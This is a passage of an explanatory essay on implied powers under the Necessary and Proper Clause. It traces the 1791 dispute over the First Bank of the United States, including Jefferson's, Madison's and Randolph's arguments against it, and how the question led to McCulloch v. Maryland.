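# Implied powers from the 1791 national bank dispute to McCulloch v. Maryland

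## The national bank and the clause in dispute

An implied power is an unwritten power that comes with a grant of authority because it serves a power the grant names. The idea is older than the United States and applies wherever one person acts for another. When a farm owner appoints a manager, for example, someone eventually has to decide whether the manager may lease or even sell the land. In American constitutional law, the question is how far Congress may go beyond the powers the Constitution lists. The question became urgent in February 1791, over a bill to create a national bank, and the Supreme Court set out the leading rule in 1819, in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running software or spending money to carry out a task, now face a similar question, because nobody who assigns a task can list every step it will take.

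### The list and the clause at its end

A convention in Philadelphia drafted the Constitution in the summer of 1787, and the states ratified it in 1788. It gives Congress particular powers, which lawyers call the enumerated powers, rather than a general authority to pass whatever laws seem wise. Most of them are in Article I, section 8, where seventeen clauses cover powers such as taxing, borrowing money, regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states, coining money, setting up post offices and declaring war.

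The eighteenth and last clause of Section 8 supplements the powers listed before it. It lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" (putting into effect) those powers "and all other Powers vested by this Constitution" in the federal government or in any department or officer of it. Nothing else on the list lets Congress create a Treasury Department, for example, or set penalties for breaking federal law in general. In *Necessary and Proper Clause*, law professors Gary Lawson and Neil Siegel trace both powers to this clause, though they disagree about how much else it covers. They also point out that its usual name, the Necessary and Proper Clause, dates only from the twentieth century. In the 1780s its critics called it the Sweeping Clause.

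The drafters left little explanation of the clause. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Necessary and Proper Clause*, the wording had no direct model in earlier documents of government. It first appeared in a draft by the Committee of Detail, four lawyers and a businessman who turned the Convention's resolutions into a text. One of the lawyers, Edmund Randolph of Virginia, would have to apply the clause to the bank as Attorney General less than four years later. The delegates approved the clause unanimously on 20 August 1787, and the only debate was about government offices. James Madison, also of Virginia, wanted to add an express power to "establish all offices". Others replied that the clause already covered this, and his motion lost nine states to two.

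Congress had nothing like this clause under the Articles of Confederation, which joined the states from 1781. It could borrow money if nine of the thirteen states agreed, but it could not tax, so its treasury depended on what the state legislatures chose to raise. Article II left to each state every power not "expressly delegated" to Congress, and the word "expressly" made it hard to claim any power beyond those listed. Madison complained in *The Federalist* No. 44, a newspaper essay in favour of ratifying the Constitution, that a rigorous reading of that word would "disarm the government of all real authority whatever".

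Many people who read the new Constitution feared that it gave Congress too much power, and the Necessary and Proper Clause was one of their main targets. Patrick Henry told Virginia's ratifying convention that the clause would let Congress do as it pleased. Madison replied there that it was "at most but explanatory" and reached no further than the listed powers. Partly to calm such fears, Congress sent the states a set of amendments in 1789, including what is now the Tenth. It reserves "to the States respectively, or to the people" all powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor prohibits to the states. The amendment resembles Article II of the Articles of Confederation but omits the word "expressly." Thomas Jefferson cited it in February 1791, ten months before it was ratified, as the twelfth amendment, its number on the list Congress had sent out.

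### Hamilton's bank

Alexander Hamilton, the first Secretary of the Treasury, proposed the bank to Congress in his *Report on a National Bank*, dated 13 December 1790, and modeled it on the Bank of England. The new government had war debts to pay and taxes to collect along a thousand miles of coast, and the country had only three banks. Hamilton explained that a bank can lend and circulate more than it holds in coin, so the same stock of gold and silver supports more trade. The bank would also let the government borrow quickly in an emergency.

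Congress adopted the plan's essentials and added a twenty-year limit on the bank's life. The bank had a capital of $10 million, of which the government held $2 million and private investors $8 million. According to *The First Bank of the United States*, a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, private buyers paid for each $400 share with one quarter gold or silver and three quarters federal debt securities. They therefore needed government debt to buy bank stock, which pushed up the price of the debt. The government's $2 million was largely a matter of bookkeeping, since the bank lent back the money that paid for the shares.

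In return the bank worked as the government's banker. It collected tax revenue, held the government's deposits, moved them between cities through its branches, paid the government's bills and made it loans. Its notes circulated across the country, and Andrew Hill, in an essay also titled *The First Bank of the United States*, writes that the Treasury accepted no other bank's notes for federal taxes. Like an ordinary commercial bank, it also took deposits from the public and lent to merchants. Private directors ran the bank, which was the largest corporation in the United States, under some public checks. The charter capped interest at 6 percent, and the Treasury Secretary could demand a statement of the bank's condition every week and withdraw the government's deposits at any time.

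All of this depended on a charter of incorporation, and the charter made the bill a constitutional problem. In the eighteenth century, forming a corporation took a grant from a government, usually a special act of a legislature, and not just the filing of papers, as it does now. The grant turned a group of investors into a single legal person that could own property, sue in court and outlive its members. Jefferson, then Secretary of State, opened his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* (1791) with a list of what this charter would do. He wrote that the corporation could hold land, against the old laws of mortmain, which restricted landholding by corporations. Foreign subscribers could hold land through it, though state law commonly barred foreigners from owning any. The bank's property would pass to successors in a line fixed by the charter, regardless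 of state inheritance law, and would never revert to the state for lack of an heir. The bank would also have the sole right of banking under national authority. Jefferson opposed the bank, and Hamilton contested parts of his list, but it shows how much law a single charter could affect.

### The power the Convention did not list

The enumerated powers include several about money, but no clause mentions a bank or corporations. The omission of corporations was not an oversight, because the Convention twice considered giving Congress the power to create them.

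On 18 August 1787 Madison proposed several additional powers for Congress, including the power to "grant charters of incorporation in cases where the Public good may require them", as worded in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*. The Convention sent them all to the Committee of Detail without recorded debate, according to the National Park Service's *Saturday, August 18, 1787*. The Constitution did not include the incorporation power.

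The question of whether Congress should have the power to charter corporations came up again on 14 September 1787, three days before the delegates signed the Constitution. The fullest account is in Madison's notes, which appear in Teaching American History's *Friday, September 14*. Benjamin Franklin moved to give Congress a power to cut canals. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that the whole country would pay for them while only the places where they ran would benefit. Madison then suggested widening the motion to let Congress charter corporations when the national interest required it and the states could not manage alone. His main object, he said, was easier communication between the states. Randolph seconded him. Rufus King of Massachusetts thought the power unnecessary and warned that it would divide the states into parties. He said people in Philadelphia and New York would take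 it to mean a bank, already a contentious subject in both cities, and people elsewhere would take it to mean trading monopolies. James Wilson of Pennsylvania doubted that a bank would cause such trouble. George Mason of Virginia, who feared all monopolies, wanted the power limited to canals.

The delegates voted on canals alone, and the motion lost by eight states to three. Madison wrote in his notes that the rest "fell, of course, as including the power rejected". So the Convention never voted separately on incorporation or on a bank.

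Jefferson, who had been in France in 1787 and knew of the debate secondhand, told Washington that the Convention had rejected the power now in question, partly out of fear of a bank. That is a fair account of King's speech, but it is less certain that the eight state delegations meant the same thing by their votes. Delegates voted down proposed powers for at least two reasons: they did not want Congress to have them, or they thought Congress had them already. The motion on offices in August failed for the second reason. Minutes after the canal vote, Madison and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a power to establish a university, and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania said that was unnecessary too, because Congress's control of the future capital would suffice. King also called the incorporation power "unnecessary", and the notes do not record in which sense he meant it. The episode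 does not provide enough evidence to support either side's reading of the clause.

At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Madison proposed giving Congress the power to grant charters of incorporation, and Randolph seconded him. The Convention did not adopt the proposal, and in 1791 neither man claimed that Congress had the power anyway. Both opposed the bank.

### Washington's decision

The Senate passed the bank bill in January 1791, and the House passed it on 8 February by 39 votes to 20. Most of the support came from New England and the middle states, and most of the opposition from the South. Madison had led the attack in the House on constitutional grounds.

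Washington was undecided. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it with objections, and if he does neither, it becomes law. He first asked Randolph, the attorney general, who replied on 12 February that the Constitution did not authorise the bank. Jefferson reached the same conclusion in his opinion of 15 February. The next day Washington sent both opinions to Hamilton with a letter asking for his view of the bill's "validity and propriety".

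While Hamilton worked on his answer, Washington spoke privately with Madison several times and asked him to draft a veto message in case he needed one. *To George Washington from James Madison, 21 February 1791* gave Washington a choice between objecting to the bill as unconstitutional and objecting to it on its merits. The objections on the merits included the advantage the bill gave to investors who lived near the capital. Hamilton stayed up through the night of 22 February and delivered his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* (1791) the next day. It ran to almost 15,000 words and defended the bank against both colleagues. Washington signed the bill on 25 February.

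Madison later recalled that Washington's decision on the bank bill was close. Washington believed the bank would be useful and leaned towards a broad reading of national powers, but he had presided over the Convention and knew how the Constitution's supporters had explained it to the states. He waited so long to decide that one of the bill's backers was counting the hours, ready to argue that a veto would come too late. The public did not see the cabinet's reasoning because Washington had asked for the opinions in private.

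Some of the bill's supporters thought the constitutional objection was a cover for concerns about the location of the capital. Congress had agreed in 1790 to move the capital from Philadelphia to the Potomac, next to Virginia, and a great bank in Philadelphia might keep the capital there. Fisher Ames, a Massachusetts congressman, wrote that many of Madison's supporters laughed at the constitutional argument. William Smith of South Carolina claimed that Virginians had offered to drop it in exchange for a ten-year charter, which Madison flatly denied. Both accusers were partisans of the bank. The modern editors of Jefferson's papers accept that political manoeuvring tied the bank to the question of the capital, but they also think that Ames and Smith did not do justice to their opponents' convictions. Mixed motives would not weaken the legal argument.

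### The second bank and the Maryland tax

The bank opened in Philadelphia in December 1791 and eventually had branches in eight other cities. Its shareholders asked for a new charter in 1808. By then Jefferson's party was in power, yet Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, recommended renewal. Many of the old opponents still objected, and a growing number of state banks disliked the competition. In January 1811 the House voted against renewal by one vote. The Senate tied, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank, which closed on 3 March.

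The United States then fought the War of 1812 without a national bank, and the government's finances suffered badly. When Congress sent President Madison a bill for a new bank in January 1815, he vetoed it because he thought that particular bank would not serve its purpose. In his veto message he set the constitutional question aside because, he wrote, all three branches of government had repeatedly recognised the validity of such a bank and the nation had shown its agreement. In April 1816 he signed a charter for the second Bank of the United States. Madison had changed course by accepting that twenty-five years of practice had settled the matter, but he did not concede that his reading of the clause in 1791 had been wrong.

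The second bank resembled the first but was larger. The *Act to Incorporate the Subscribers to the Bank of the United States* (1816) set its capital at $35 million and again granted a twenty-year charter. The government again took a fifth of the capital, $7 million. Several states soon resented the bank for calling in loans, and some legislatures tried to hinder or tax it.

In 1818 Maryland passed a law taxing banks that operated in the state without a charter from its legislature. They had to issue their notes on stamped paper from the state or pay $15,000 a year. Although the law was worded generally, it applied only to the Baltimore branch of the Bank of the United States. The branch's cashier, James William McCulloh, issued notes on unstamped paper to a Baltimore resident named George Williams. An informer, John James, sued for the penalty, half of which would go to whoever reported the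 offence. James won in the Baltimore County Court, and Maryland's Court of Appeals upheld the judgment.

McCulloh and the bank took the case to the Supreme Court, where a clerk misspelled his name as "McCulloch," the spelling still used in the case's name. Maryland's lawyers argued that Congress had never had the power to create the bank, which reopened the question Washington had put to his cabinet in 1791. The Court heard the case over several days in February and March 1819 and ruled unanimously for the bank on 6 March.

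## Jefferson's view that only indispensable means are allowed

Jefferson took the strictest view of implied powers. He told Washington in 1791 that Congress may use a power the Constitution does not name only if a named power would be worthless without it. He started from what became the Tenth Amendment, and wrote that one step past its limits would give Congress "a boundless field of power, no longer susceptible of any definition". He then checked whether any of the named powers authorized the bank, and next whether either of two general phrases did.

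### The named powers and the general welfare

Jefferson considered three powers named in the Constitution. He argued that the bill did not exercise the taxing power, because it laid no tax and paid no debt. He added that if it had been a bill to raise money, it would have been unconstitutional because it began in the Senate, and revenue bills must begin in the House. Nor did the bill borrow money, since the bank's owners would remain free to refuse the government a loan. The government was to put $2 million into the bank and then borrow it back, but Jefferson thought that the borrowing would really be a payment, even if people called it a loan.

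Jefferson argued that creating a bank was not a way of regulating commerce. Someone who sets up a bank creates notes that people can trade, but a farmer who grows a bushel of wheat or a miner who digs up the silver for a dollar also creates something to trade, and neither regulates commerce by doing so. Even if the bill did regulate commerce, Jefferson thought it would reach too far, because it would affect trade within each state as much as trade between states, and Congress had no power over trade within a state.

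Creating a bank, then, is not itself a way of taxing, borrowing or regulating commerce. A bank might still be a means to those things, so the case depended on the Constitution's general phrases.

The Constitution lets Congress lay taxes to pay the debts and provide for the general welfare of the United States. Jefferson read this to mean that Congress could tax only for those purposes, and that it had no separate power to do whatever would promote the general welfare. He relied on a standard rule of interpretation, that a phrase with two possible meanings should be given the one that leaves the rest of the document some use. If "general welfare" were a separate power, the Constitution's list of Congress's other powers would be useless. Congress could do whatever it judged good for the country, and since it would be the only judge, it could also do "whatever evil they pleased".

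### "Necessary" and "convenient"

That left the Necessary and Proper Clause. Jefferson argued that Congress could carry out all its listed powers without a bank, so a bank was not necessary and the clause did not authorise one. The bank's supporters had said it would make taxes easier to collect. Jefferson was willing to suppose this was true, but he answered that the clause covers "necessary" means, not "convenient" ones.

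The best argument for Jefferson's test is his own, that a rule allowing convenient means would allow every power. The list of federal powers is long, and almost anything a government might want to do will help with something on it. There is no unlisted power, he wrote, that "ingenuity may not torture into a convenience" for one of the listed ones. The list would then amount to the single, unlimited power he had just refused to find in "general welfare". So "necessary" had to mean "those means without which the grant of the power would be nugatory", or worthless. In 1800 he made the same complaint with a joke about a chain of necessities that led from national defence to a copper-mining company.

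The drafters had written out seventeen clauses of powers, and their supporters had told the states that the list was a limit. A reading of the eighteenth clause so loose that the other seventeen no longer limit anything is therefore probably wrong, even if it fits how people ordinarily used the word "necessary".

But this reason does not establish Jefferson's conclusion. Even if "convenient" is too loose a standard, the right one could fall between "convenient" and "indispensable". In *What McCulloch v. Maryland Got Wrong*, Calabresi, Kostial and Lawson (2023) raise the same objection to Marshall, who they argue refuted only the strictest reading and then adopted a very loose one. Their study of usage in the founding period found that "necessary" meant considerably more than "useful", but they do not conclude that it meant "indispensable".

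Jefferson was not alone in reading "necessary" strictly. Calabresi and colleagues quote William Giles of Virginia, who told the House that a necessary means was one "without which the end could not be produced". Some of the bank's supporters argued that it met this standard. Elias Boudinot of New Jersey used nearly the same words as Giles, describing the bank as a means the government could not do without, and Fisher Ames called it "indispensably necessary". Theodore Sedgwick of Massachusetts rejected the strict standard, saying that Congress could use the "known and usual means" to its ends. Calabresi and colleagues say that none of the members who read the word strictly gave reasons for doing so, but Jefferson gave some in his opinion.

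### Moving the money without a bank

Under this test, Jefferson had to show that the government could manage without the bank. In his reading of Hamilton's report, the bank's main practical benefit was that the Treasury would no longer have to cart tax money to the capital and back.

Jefferson argued that most of that carting was already avoidable. The Treasury collected taxes in every state, where it also owed interest on the public debt and salaries to resident federal officers. It could pay those people with treasury orders, which were written instructions to the local tax collector to hand over money he already held. Most of the tax money would then never leave the state.

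In most states some tax money would be left over for the expenses of the capital. Jefferson proposed moving it by bills of exchange, which merchants used to settle debts at a distance. If Virginians had sold more to Philadelphia than they had bought there, for example, Philadelphia merchants would owe them the difference. A collector in Virginia could use tax money to buy the right to that payment, and the Treasury could then collect it in Philadelphia without moving any coin. If the state had not sold more than it bought, someone would have to carry the coin, and Jefferson argued that "all the banks in the world" could not change that.

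Jefferson thought the existing banks could help too, and would compete for the government's business. The one in Philadelphia already issued post-notes, a kind of banknote payable at a later date, which federal tax collectors in any state would pay under an arrangement with the Treasury. Moving the money without a national bank, he wrote, "may be done, and has been done, and well done". Under the bill, the government would have to accept the national bank's terms, and could not use another bank if that one refused its business. Jefferson granted that a national bank's notes might be somewhat more convenient than treasury orders. But a bank whose notes circulated all over the world would be more convenient still, he argued, and nobody supposed that this gave anyone the power to create one.

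Jefferson's account of how to move tax money is detailed and fairly persuasive, but it says little about the bank's other uses. Hamilton had also promised quick loans in an emergency, and Jefferson said only that the bank's owners might decline to lend. He passed over the increase in paper money because he considered it a defect.

Jefferson also set a strict standard because the charter would override state laws on landholding, inheritance and monopoly, which he called the pillars of the whole legal system. He argued that the Constitution did not let Congress break down these laws "for a shade or two of convenience", but only for "a necessity invincible by any other means". This passage suggests a more moderate principle than his definition of "necessary" does, because the need Congress must show could depend on how much existing law a bill would displace. A bill that displaced none might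 then need less justification. Jefferson did not develop this idea, and his definition does not allow for it.

Jefferson's last paragraph is surprisingly mild. He told Washington that the president's veto exists to protect the executive, the courts and the states from Congress, and that this bill invaded the rights of the states. But he advised Washington to sign it unless his mind was "tolerably clear" that it was unauthorised. If the arguments were evenly balanced, Washington should defer to the legislature. Giles, by contrast, had told the House that a mere doubt about the bill's constitutionality was reason enough to reject it, according to the record of its debate, *On the Establishment of a National Bank*. The two men were advising different people, and a legislator can reasonably be more cautious about passing a law than a president about vetoing one. Still, Jefferson set a strict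 test for Congress while telling the president to veto only if the bill clearly failed it. Washington never recorded what he thought "necessary" meant. If he still found the arguments evenly balanced after ten days, he could have signed the bill on Jefferson's advice.

### Maryland's lawyers in 1819

Twenty-eight years later, Maryland's lawyers argued for Jefferson's definition before the Supreme Court, as Calabresi and colleagues recount. Walter Jones told the justices that "necessary" and "needful" both meant "indispensably requisite", and that a looser sense would change the character of a government of limited powers. Luther Martin, the state's attorney general, said that during the ratification debates the Constitution's supporters had denied that it contained "a vast variety of powers, lurking under the generality of its ...". If they had admitted to such powers, he argued, the states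 might never have ratified it.

Maryland's side also repeated Jefferson's factual claim, now with better evidence. Joseph Hopkinson argued that state banks could have done everything people wanted from a national bank in 1791, and by 1819 there were many more state banks. The federal government had also taxed, borrowed and fought a war without a national bank in the years between the first and the second. It did so badly, but its powers were not nugatory. Under the strict test, that experience should have won the case for Maryland.

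Marshall drew the opposite lesson from the same years. In his opinion, which Justia reproduces, he wrote that a short experience of the resulting "embarrassments" had convinced even the bank's most determined opponents that the country needed one. He also rejected the argument from state banks, writing that the Constitution was not intended to make the federal government depend on the states for the means of doing its work, because a state could withhold them. In 1791 Jefferson had worried about depending on the national bank itself, a private company that could refuse the government's terms. Both risks were real, and a test of indispensability provides no way to weigh them against each other.

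### Clerks and collectors

Daniel Webster, one of the bank's lawyers, told the Court that if Congress could use only indispensable means, "the government would hardly exist". In *McCulloch v. Maryland and the Incoherence of Enumerationism*, David Schwartz (2021) tries to show why with ordinary cases.

The Constitution empowers Congress to establish post offices but does not mention hiring people to work in them. A post office could in theory operate without a postmaster or clerks if people left letters in a room and came back to look for their own. The service would be dreadful, but as Schwartz puts it, carrying out a power badly is not the same as having no power at all. Marshall used a similar example in *McCulloch*. He wrote that Congress has executed its power once it has established post offices and post roads, and that one could plausibly say that neither carrying the mail nor punishing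 people who rob it is indispensable. Likewise, courts could go on deciding cases if nobody punished perjury.

Import duties were the main source of federal revenue in the early republic. Congress could have let merchants declare their own cargoes and pay what they owed, much as taxpayers now report their own incomes. Many would have cheated, but the government would still have received some revenue, so customs collectors were not indispensable either. Schwartz concludes that if Jefferson's test forbids clerks and collectors, it comes close to forbidding implied powers altogether.

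A defender of Jefferson could reasonably reply that a power can be "nugatory" even if it has some effect. A post office that loses most of the mail is worthless in practice, and so is a tax that only honest people pay. On this reading, clerks and collectors easily pass Jefferson's test. Maryland's lawyers seem to have read the test this way, since Schwartz quotes Jones conceding that the power to collect taxes implies a power to appoint revenue officers, though not a power to set up "a great banking corporation".

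However, this reply makes "necessary" a matter of degree, since people will disagree about how badly a power may work before it counts as worthless. Jefferson himself wrote of the "degree of necessity" that could justify an unlisted power. The bank could then qualify in some circumstances, for instance if the Treasury could not pay an army without it. Jones's distinction between a tax collector and a banking corporation also seems to rest on the size of the power as much as on how badly the government needs it.

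Schwartz also argues that Jefferson and his followers almost certainly meant the test to keep the national government weak or dependent on the states. Their writings give this claim some support, but the modern editors of Jefferson's papers call him and Madison consistent nationalists who had often upheld implied powers before 1791. The editors treat the strict reading as a defence against the direction of Hamilton's policies. That history makes Jefferson look inconsistent, but it does not show that he wanted a weak government, and in any case the test has to be judged by what it would allow.

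### When several means would serve

The practical reading also does not solve a logical problem that Marshall identified in *United States v. Fisher* (1805), fourteen years before *McCulloch*. The case concerned a law that gave the federal government priority over all other creditors, including the states, when someone who owed it money became insolvent. Mikhail (2019) recounts the argument in *McCulloch, Slavery, and the Sweeping Clause*. Jared Ingersoll, one of Fisher's lawyers, asked why such a law was necessary. Alexander Dallas replied for the government that Congress may borrow, so it must repay. To repay, it must raise revenue and protect that revenue from fraud, and for this the government had to be paid first.

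The Court upheld the law in *United States v. Fisher*. Marshall wrote that if only indispensable means were lawful, then whenever several systems would work, an opponent could reject each one as unnecessary by pointing to the others. He therefore held that Congress had to be free to choose among them.

In Jefferson's own example, the Treasury has surplus tax money in Virginia and needs it in Philadelphia. It could send the coin by wagon, buy bills of exchange, or use the Philadelphia bank's post-notes. None of these methods is indispensable, because the Treasury could use another. All of them therefore fail the test, although the Treasury must use one or leave the money where it is. Jefferson wanted to permit whatever keeps a granted power from being nugatory, but applying his definition to one method at a time makes a power nugatory whenever there is more than one way to use it. It also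 has the odd result that an invention can take a power away, because if a wagon were the only lawful way to move coin, it would stop being lawful once somebody thought of a second way.

One way to avoid this problem is to apply the test to the whole group of methods rather than to each one. The Treasury plainly needs some way of moving money, so Congress may choose one. But a national bank is also a way of moving money, so Congress could choose that.

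Jefferson's text offers a better way out of the paradox. He objected to the bank because the government could do the work "without this assumption" of an unlisted power, not merely because alternatives existed. On this view, treasury orders are acceptable because the government is only spending its own money, whereas a bank requires Congress to create a corporation. Congress should use means that need an unlisted power only when no other means are left. This avoids the paradox as long as there is a clear line between acts that need an unlisted power and acts that do not. Schwartz doubts that there is one. He argues that Congress could perhaps fix a standard of weights and measures simply by declaring it, but that nearly every other listed power takes buildings, staff and penalties that the Constitution never mentions. If he is right, treasury orders and the bank both rest on unlisted powers,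 and they differ in how large or intrusive those powers are.

Both sides could have used the point from *Fisher* in 1819, but Calabresi and colleagues note that neither side's lawyers cited the case and Marshall did not mention it. They also stress that such arguments prove little. It would be strange if Congress could never choose between two adequate means, but that does not mean Congress may use anything that helps.

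### The best or least intrusive means

The obvious fix is to let Congress use one of several possible means, provided that it is the best. Some opponents of the bank took this position in the House in 1791, arguing, in Schwartz's summary, that a law was not necessary and proper if a workable alternative respected the states' rights more. The best means would then be the one that achieves the goal with the least intrusion on the states. This version would explain why Jefferson cared so much about state property law, and it removes the paradox because Congress can use one of the competing means.

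Schwartz objects that a law can be best in many ways, and the Constitution does not choose among them. The best tax might be the one that raises the most money, or the one that balances revenue against the interests of taxpayers or of states. Even people who agree on the standard will disagree about which law meets it. He thinks the rule therefore ends up at one of two extremes. If "best" means the best that Congress could manage in the circumstances, almost every law qualifies and the rule limits nothing. If it means the least intrusive on the states, Congress could nearly always have done something milder, so the rule becomes the strict test again.

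The second half of that dilemma is not quite fair. Doing nothing is always the least intrusive course, so anyone who proposes the rule must have in mind the least intrusive means that still does the job. The difficulty is in saying how well it must do the job. If a milder alternative has to work equally well, the national bank might be allowed, because treasury orders and scattered state banks were probably clumsier. If the alternative only has to work tolerably, the bank is ruled out, but someone has to decide what is tolerable. Jefferson chose the lower standard when he called the difference between a bank and treasury orders "a little difference in the degree of convenience", and he gave no general rule for how large a difference would count.

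Schwartz also objects that a best-means rule would leave the comparison of means to judges. Anyone who lost a vote in Congress could claim that the law was unconstitutional because there was a better policy. The Supreme Court would then have to review the quality of ordinary legislation, and the Convention had three times rejected a council to do something similar. Judges already compare means under strict scrutiny, to which Schwartz likens the rule. Under that test, a court strikes down a law unless the government has tailored it narrowly to a compelling interest. But courts reserve the test for particular kinds of law, such as those that restrict speech because of its content, and applying it to every customs and postal bill would be much more work.

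Jefferson was advising on a veto rather than a lawsuit, and his advice to defer to Congress when the arguments balance would spare a president some of this work. But "best" is so debatable a standard that the arguments would balance very often, and a president who followed his advice would sign most of the bills the rule was meant to stop.

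## Madison's and Randolph's view that implied powers must be minor and natural

James Madison made the size of a power part of the test for implied powers in 1791, before Walter Jones also objected to the size of the power to charter the bank. Madison and Edmund Randolph both accepted that Congress had implied powers, and neither defined "necessary" as "indispensable". Both still concluded that Congress could not charter the bank, though Randolph rejected one of Madison's main arguments.

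### Madison's rules of interpretation

In his *Speech in Congress Opposing the National Bank* of 2 February 1791, Madison first argued on policy grounds that several banks around the country would do more good than one, because a bank mainly helps merchants near it and the government paid interest on its debt in every state. On whether Congress had the authority to create a bank, he said the Constitution was "a grant of particular powers only", which left all other powers in other hands.

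Madison proposed five rules for interpreting the Constitution. An interpretation that destroys the basic character of the government must be wrong. Readers have to accept the consequences of a clear meaning, but can use the consequences to help settle a doubtful one. In disputed cases, the intention of the parties is a proper guide, and what people said about the document at the time is reasonable evidence of that intention. The fifth rule, the important one for the bank, was that deciding whether a power is implied depends on both how closely it is attached to a named power and "the degree of its importance", because the drafters were less likely to leave a more important power for readers to infer.

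The fifth rule matches how people usually give instructions. An owner who appoints a farm manager expects the manager to mend fences without being told. Selling half the land to pay off debts might also help the farm, but an owner who wanted to allow that would probably have said so. Since the rule is about what is probable, an important power might still be implied if it was attached closely enough to a named one. Madison did not explain how to weigh importance against closeness.

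Madison read the Necessary and Proper Clause as covering only means that the end required and that were "incident to the nature of the specified powers". He thought the clause only declared what would have followed without it, that Congress could use the appropriate, "technical" means of carrying out each power. This test is looser than Jefferson's because it allows the government to hire a tax collector, a direct means of collecting a tax, even if it could get by without one. But it excludes means that merely help. Madison pointed to the bill's preamble, which justified the bank as "conducive" to managing the finances and likely to make loans easier to get, and asked whether anyone could think those words meant the same as "necessary and proper".

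Madison said the bank bill "does not borrow a shilling". Its supporters answered that the bank would make people able to lend. Madison thought this reading of the power to borrow was no more natural than one that let Congress force people to lend, and he warned that a chain of such implications could reach every subject of legislation. Fisher Ames replied that forced loans would be an abuse of the power and so proved nothing about its proper use. Ames had a point, since a forced loan takes something from the lender and a bank that lends willingly does not. Still, Madison was asking what the words "borrow money" cover, and a harmless measure can fall outside them.

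### Why a charter was too important to imply

Madison found evidence for his fifth rule in the Constitution's list of powers. Congress may regulate the value of money, yet the Constitution separately lets it punish counterfeiters. Congress may declare war, yet the Constitution also lists a power to raise armies, and then another to make rules for them. Madison argued that each added power is closer to the one before it than a bank is to borrowing. He concluded that drafters who spelled out the power to raise armies would not have left a bank to inference. He admitted that no document, especially one written by a group, has a reason for every inclusion and omission, but he thought the examples were enough to show a pattern.

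Madison also had to show that incorporation was an important power. A charter creates a legal person with civil rights, which he compared to naturalising a foreigner, a power the Constitution names. The bank could make by-laws that were not contrary to law, but the bill did not say whose law. If it meant federal law, of which there was very little in 1791, the by-laws might override state laws. If it meant state law, any state could defeat the bank. The bank could also hold land in the states, though he said Congress itself could not buy land there without the state legislature's consent. The bill also created a monopoly, bound later Congresses for twenty years, and would lead to new criminal penalties, perhaps including death.

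Madison concluded that incorporation was not an "accessary or subaltern power" (a subordinate one) but "a distinct, an independent and substantive prerogative". Writers now call this a great power, meaning one so important or independent that the Constitution has to grant it expressly.

Several of Madison's examples concern this particular charter rather than charters in general. Many of them would not apply to a bank with a five-year term, no monopoly and no land. They are good evidence that the bank was important, but weaker evidence that Congress can never create a corporation. Only the argument about legal persons applies to every charter, and it applies equally to a company formed to run one ferry. Madison did not say whether his rule depended on how important a kind of power is in general or how important a particular use of it is.

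Some of the bank's supporters based their case on what any national government needs. Madison answered that the Necessary and Proper Clause covers only what is necessary to carry out the enumerated powers, not whatever is necessary for the government or the union. He said that if the Constitution had left out the power to make treaties, the omission "could only have been lamented", or repaired by an amendment, however badly the country needed treaties.

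That result is harsh, but it fits his fifth rule, because making treaties is very important and not a detail of another listed power. A critic could reply that the power to declare war implies a power to end it, usually by treaty. Madison would then have had to decide whether the close connection between peace treaties and war outweighed the treaties' importance, and he gave no way to decide this in his speech.

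### What the Constitution's supporters had promised

Under his third and fourth rules, Madison turned to the ratification debates. He read the House passages from the Pennsylvania, Virginia and North Carolina conventions in which supporters of the Constitution had said that the Necessary and Proper Clause added no powers. He would not vouch for the accuracy of the printed speeches, but he thought the general impression was right. Supporters had also argued that the Constitution did not need a bill of rights because Congress had only the powers it was given. If remote implications were allowed, Madison said, nobody could have proved that Congress lacked power over the press. He warned that people would say the Constitution's "adoption was brought about by one set of arguments" and its administration now followed another.

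Madison had written in *The Federalist* No. 44 that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised", which was awkward for his case against the bank. The law professor Robert Reinstein (2016), in *The Limits of Congressional Power*, reads this as a broad view of implied powers, and it does sound much more generous than Madison's speech. However, the same sentence adds that a general power includes "every particular power necessary for doing it", which brings back the disputed word "necessary". It also does not address how important an implied power may be. The essay and the speech differ a great deal in tone but do not quite contradict each other.

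Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts attacked the essay for a different reason. Gerry and Randolph had both refused to sign the Constitution in 1787, partly because of this clause, but in 1791 Gerry defended the bank with a broad reading of it. He complained that the bank's opponents made the clause meaningless by saying Congress would have had the same powers without it. According to the record of the debate, *On the Establishment of a National Bank*, he called this part of *The Federalist* "a political heresy". Gerry said its author had meant it to "lull the consciences" of the Constitution's opponents and now probably hoped it would die along with the opposition.

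Gerry's taunt did Madison less harm than it seems to. If the Constitution's defenders won votes by promising a narrow reading, the people who ratified it relied on that promise, whatever the author privately believed. A clause that only declares a rule can also be useful. A reader in 1788 could reasonably have wondered whether the word "expressly" in the Articles of Confederation still bound Congress, and the Necessary and Proper Clause made clear that it did not.

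### The answers in the House

Ames took the broadest position. He told the House that a legislature may pursue the ends of the government by every means the Constitution does not positively prohibit. He then reversed Madison's example, asking whether Congress would have the power to declare war but no means of fighting one if the Constitution had not mentioned armies.

Madison could have answered under the fifth rule that armies are so closely tied to war that Congress would have had the power to raise them even if the Constitution had not listed it. But that answer weakens his argument from the list. If the drafters listed armies although nobody would have doubted the power, they may just have been careful, and the omission of banks would be weak evidence that they meant to deny Congress the power to create one.

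The bank's supporters also distinguished a power's rank from its importance. As Reinstein summarises them, they treated the listed powers as the great ends of the government and everything else as subordinate means. Theodore Sedgwick said that the Constitution left the means to the "honest and sober discretion" of the legislature, because it could not list them all without becoming a complete code of laws. On this view a bank could be very important and still be subordinate in law, because Congress could create it only to serve a listed power. If the Constitution had listed incorporation as a separate power, Congress could have chartered companies for any purpose. This is a good reply to the claim that incorporation is always an independent power, but it does not answer Madison's point about probability, since people who delegate authority often mention a very large means even when it serves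 an end they have already named.

Ames added that nobody doubted Congress could set up a bank that the government owned and ran. He asked why Congress, if it could do the business badly, could not add the corporate form that would let it be done well. This narrowed the dispute to the charter, but Madison objected mostly to the charter anyway. Unlike the chartered bank, a Treasury office that took deposits would not have given private investors a monopoly.

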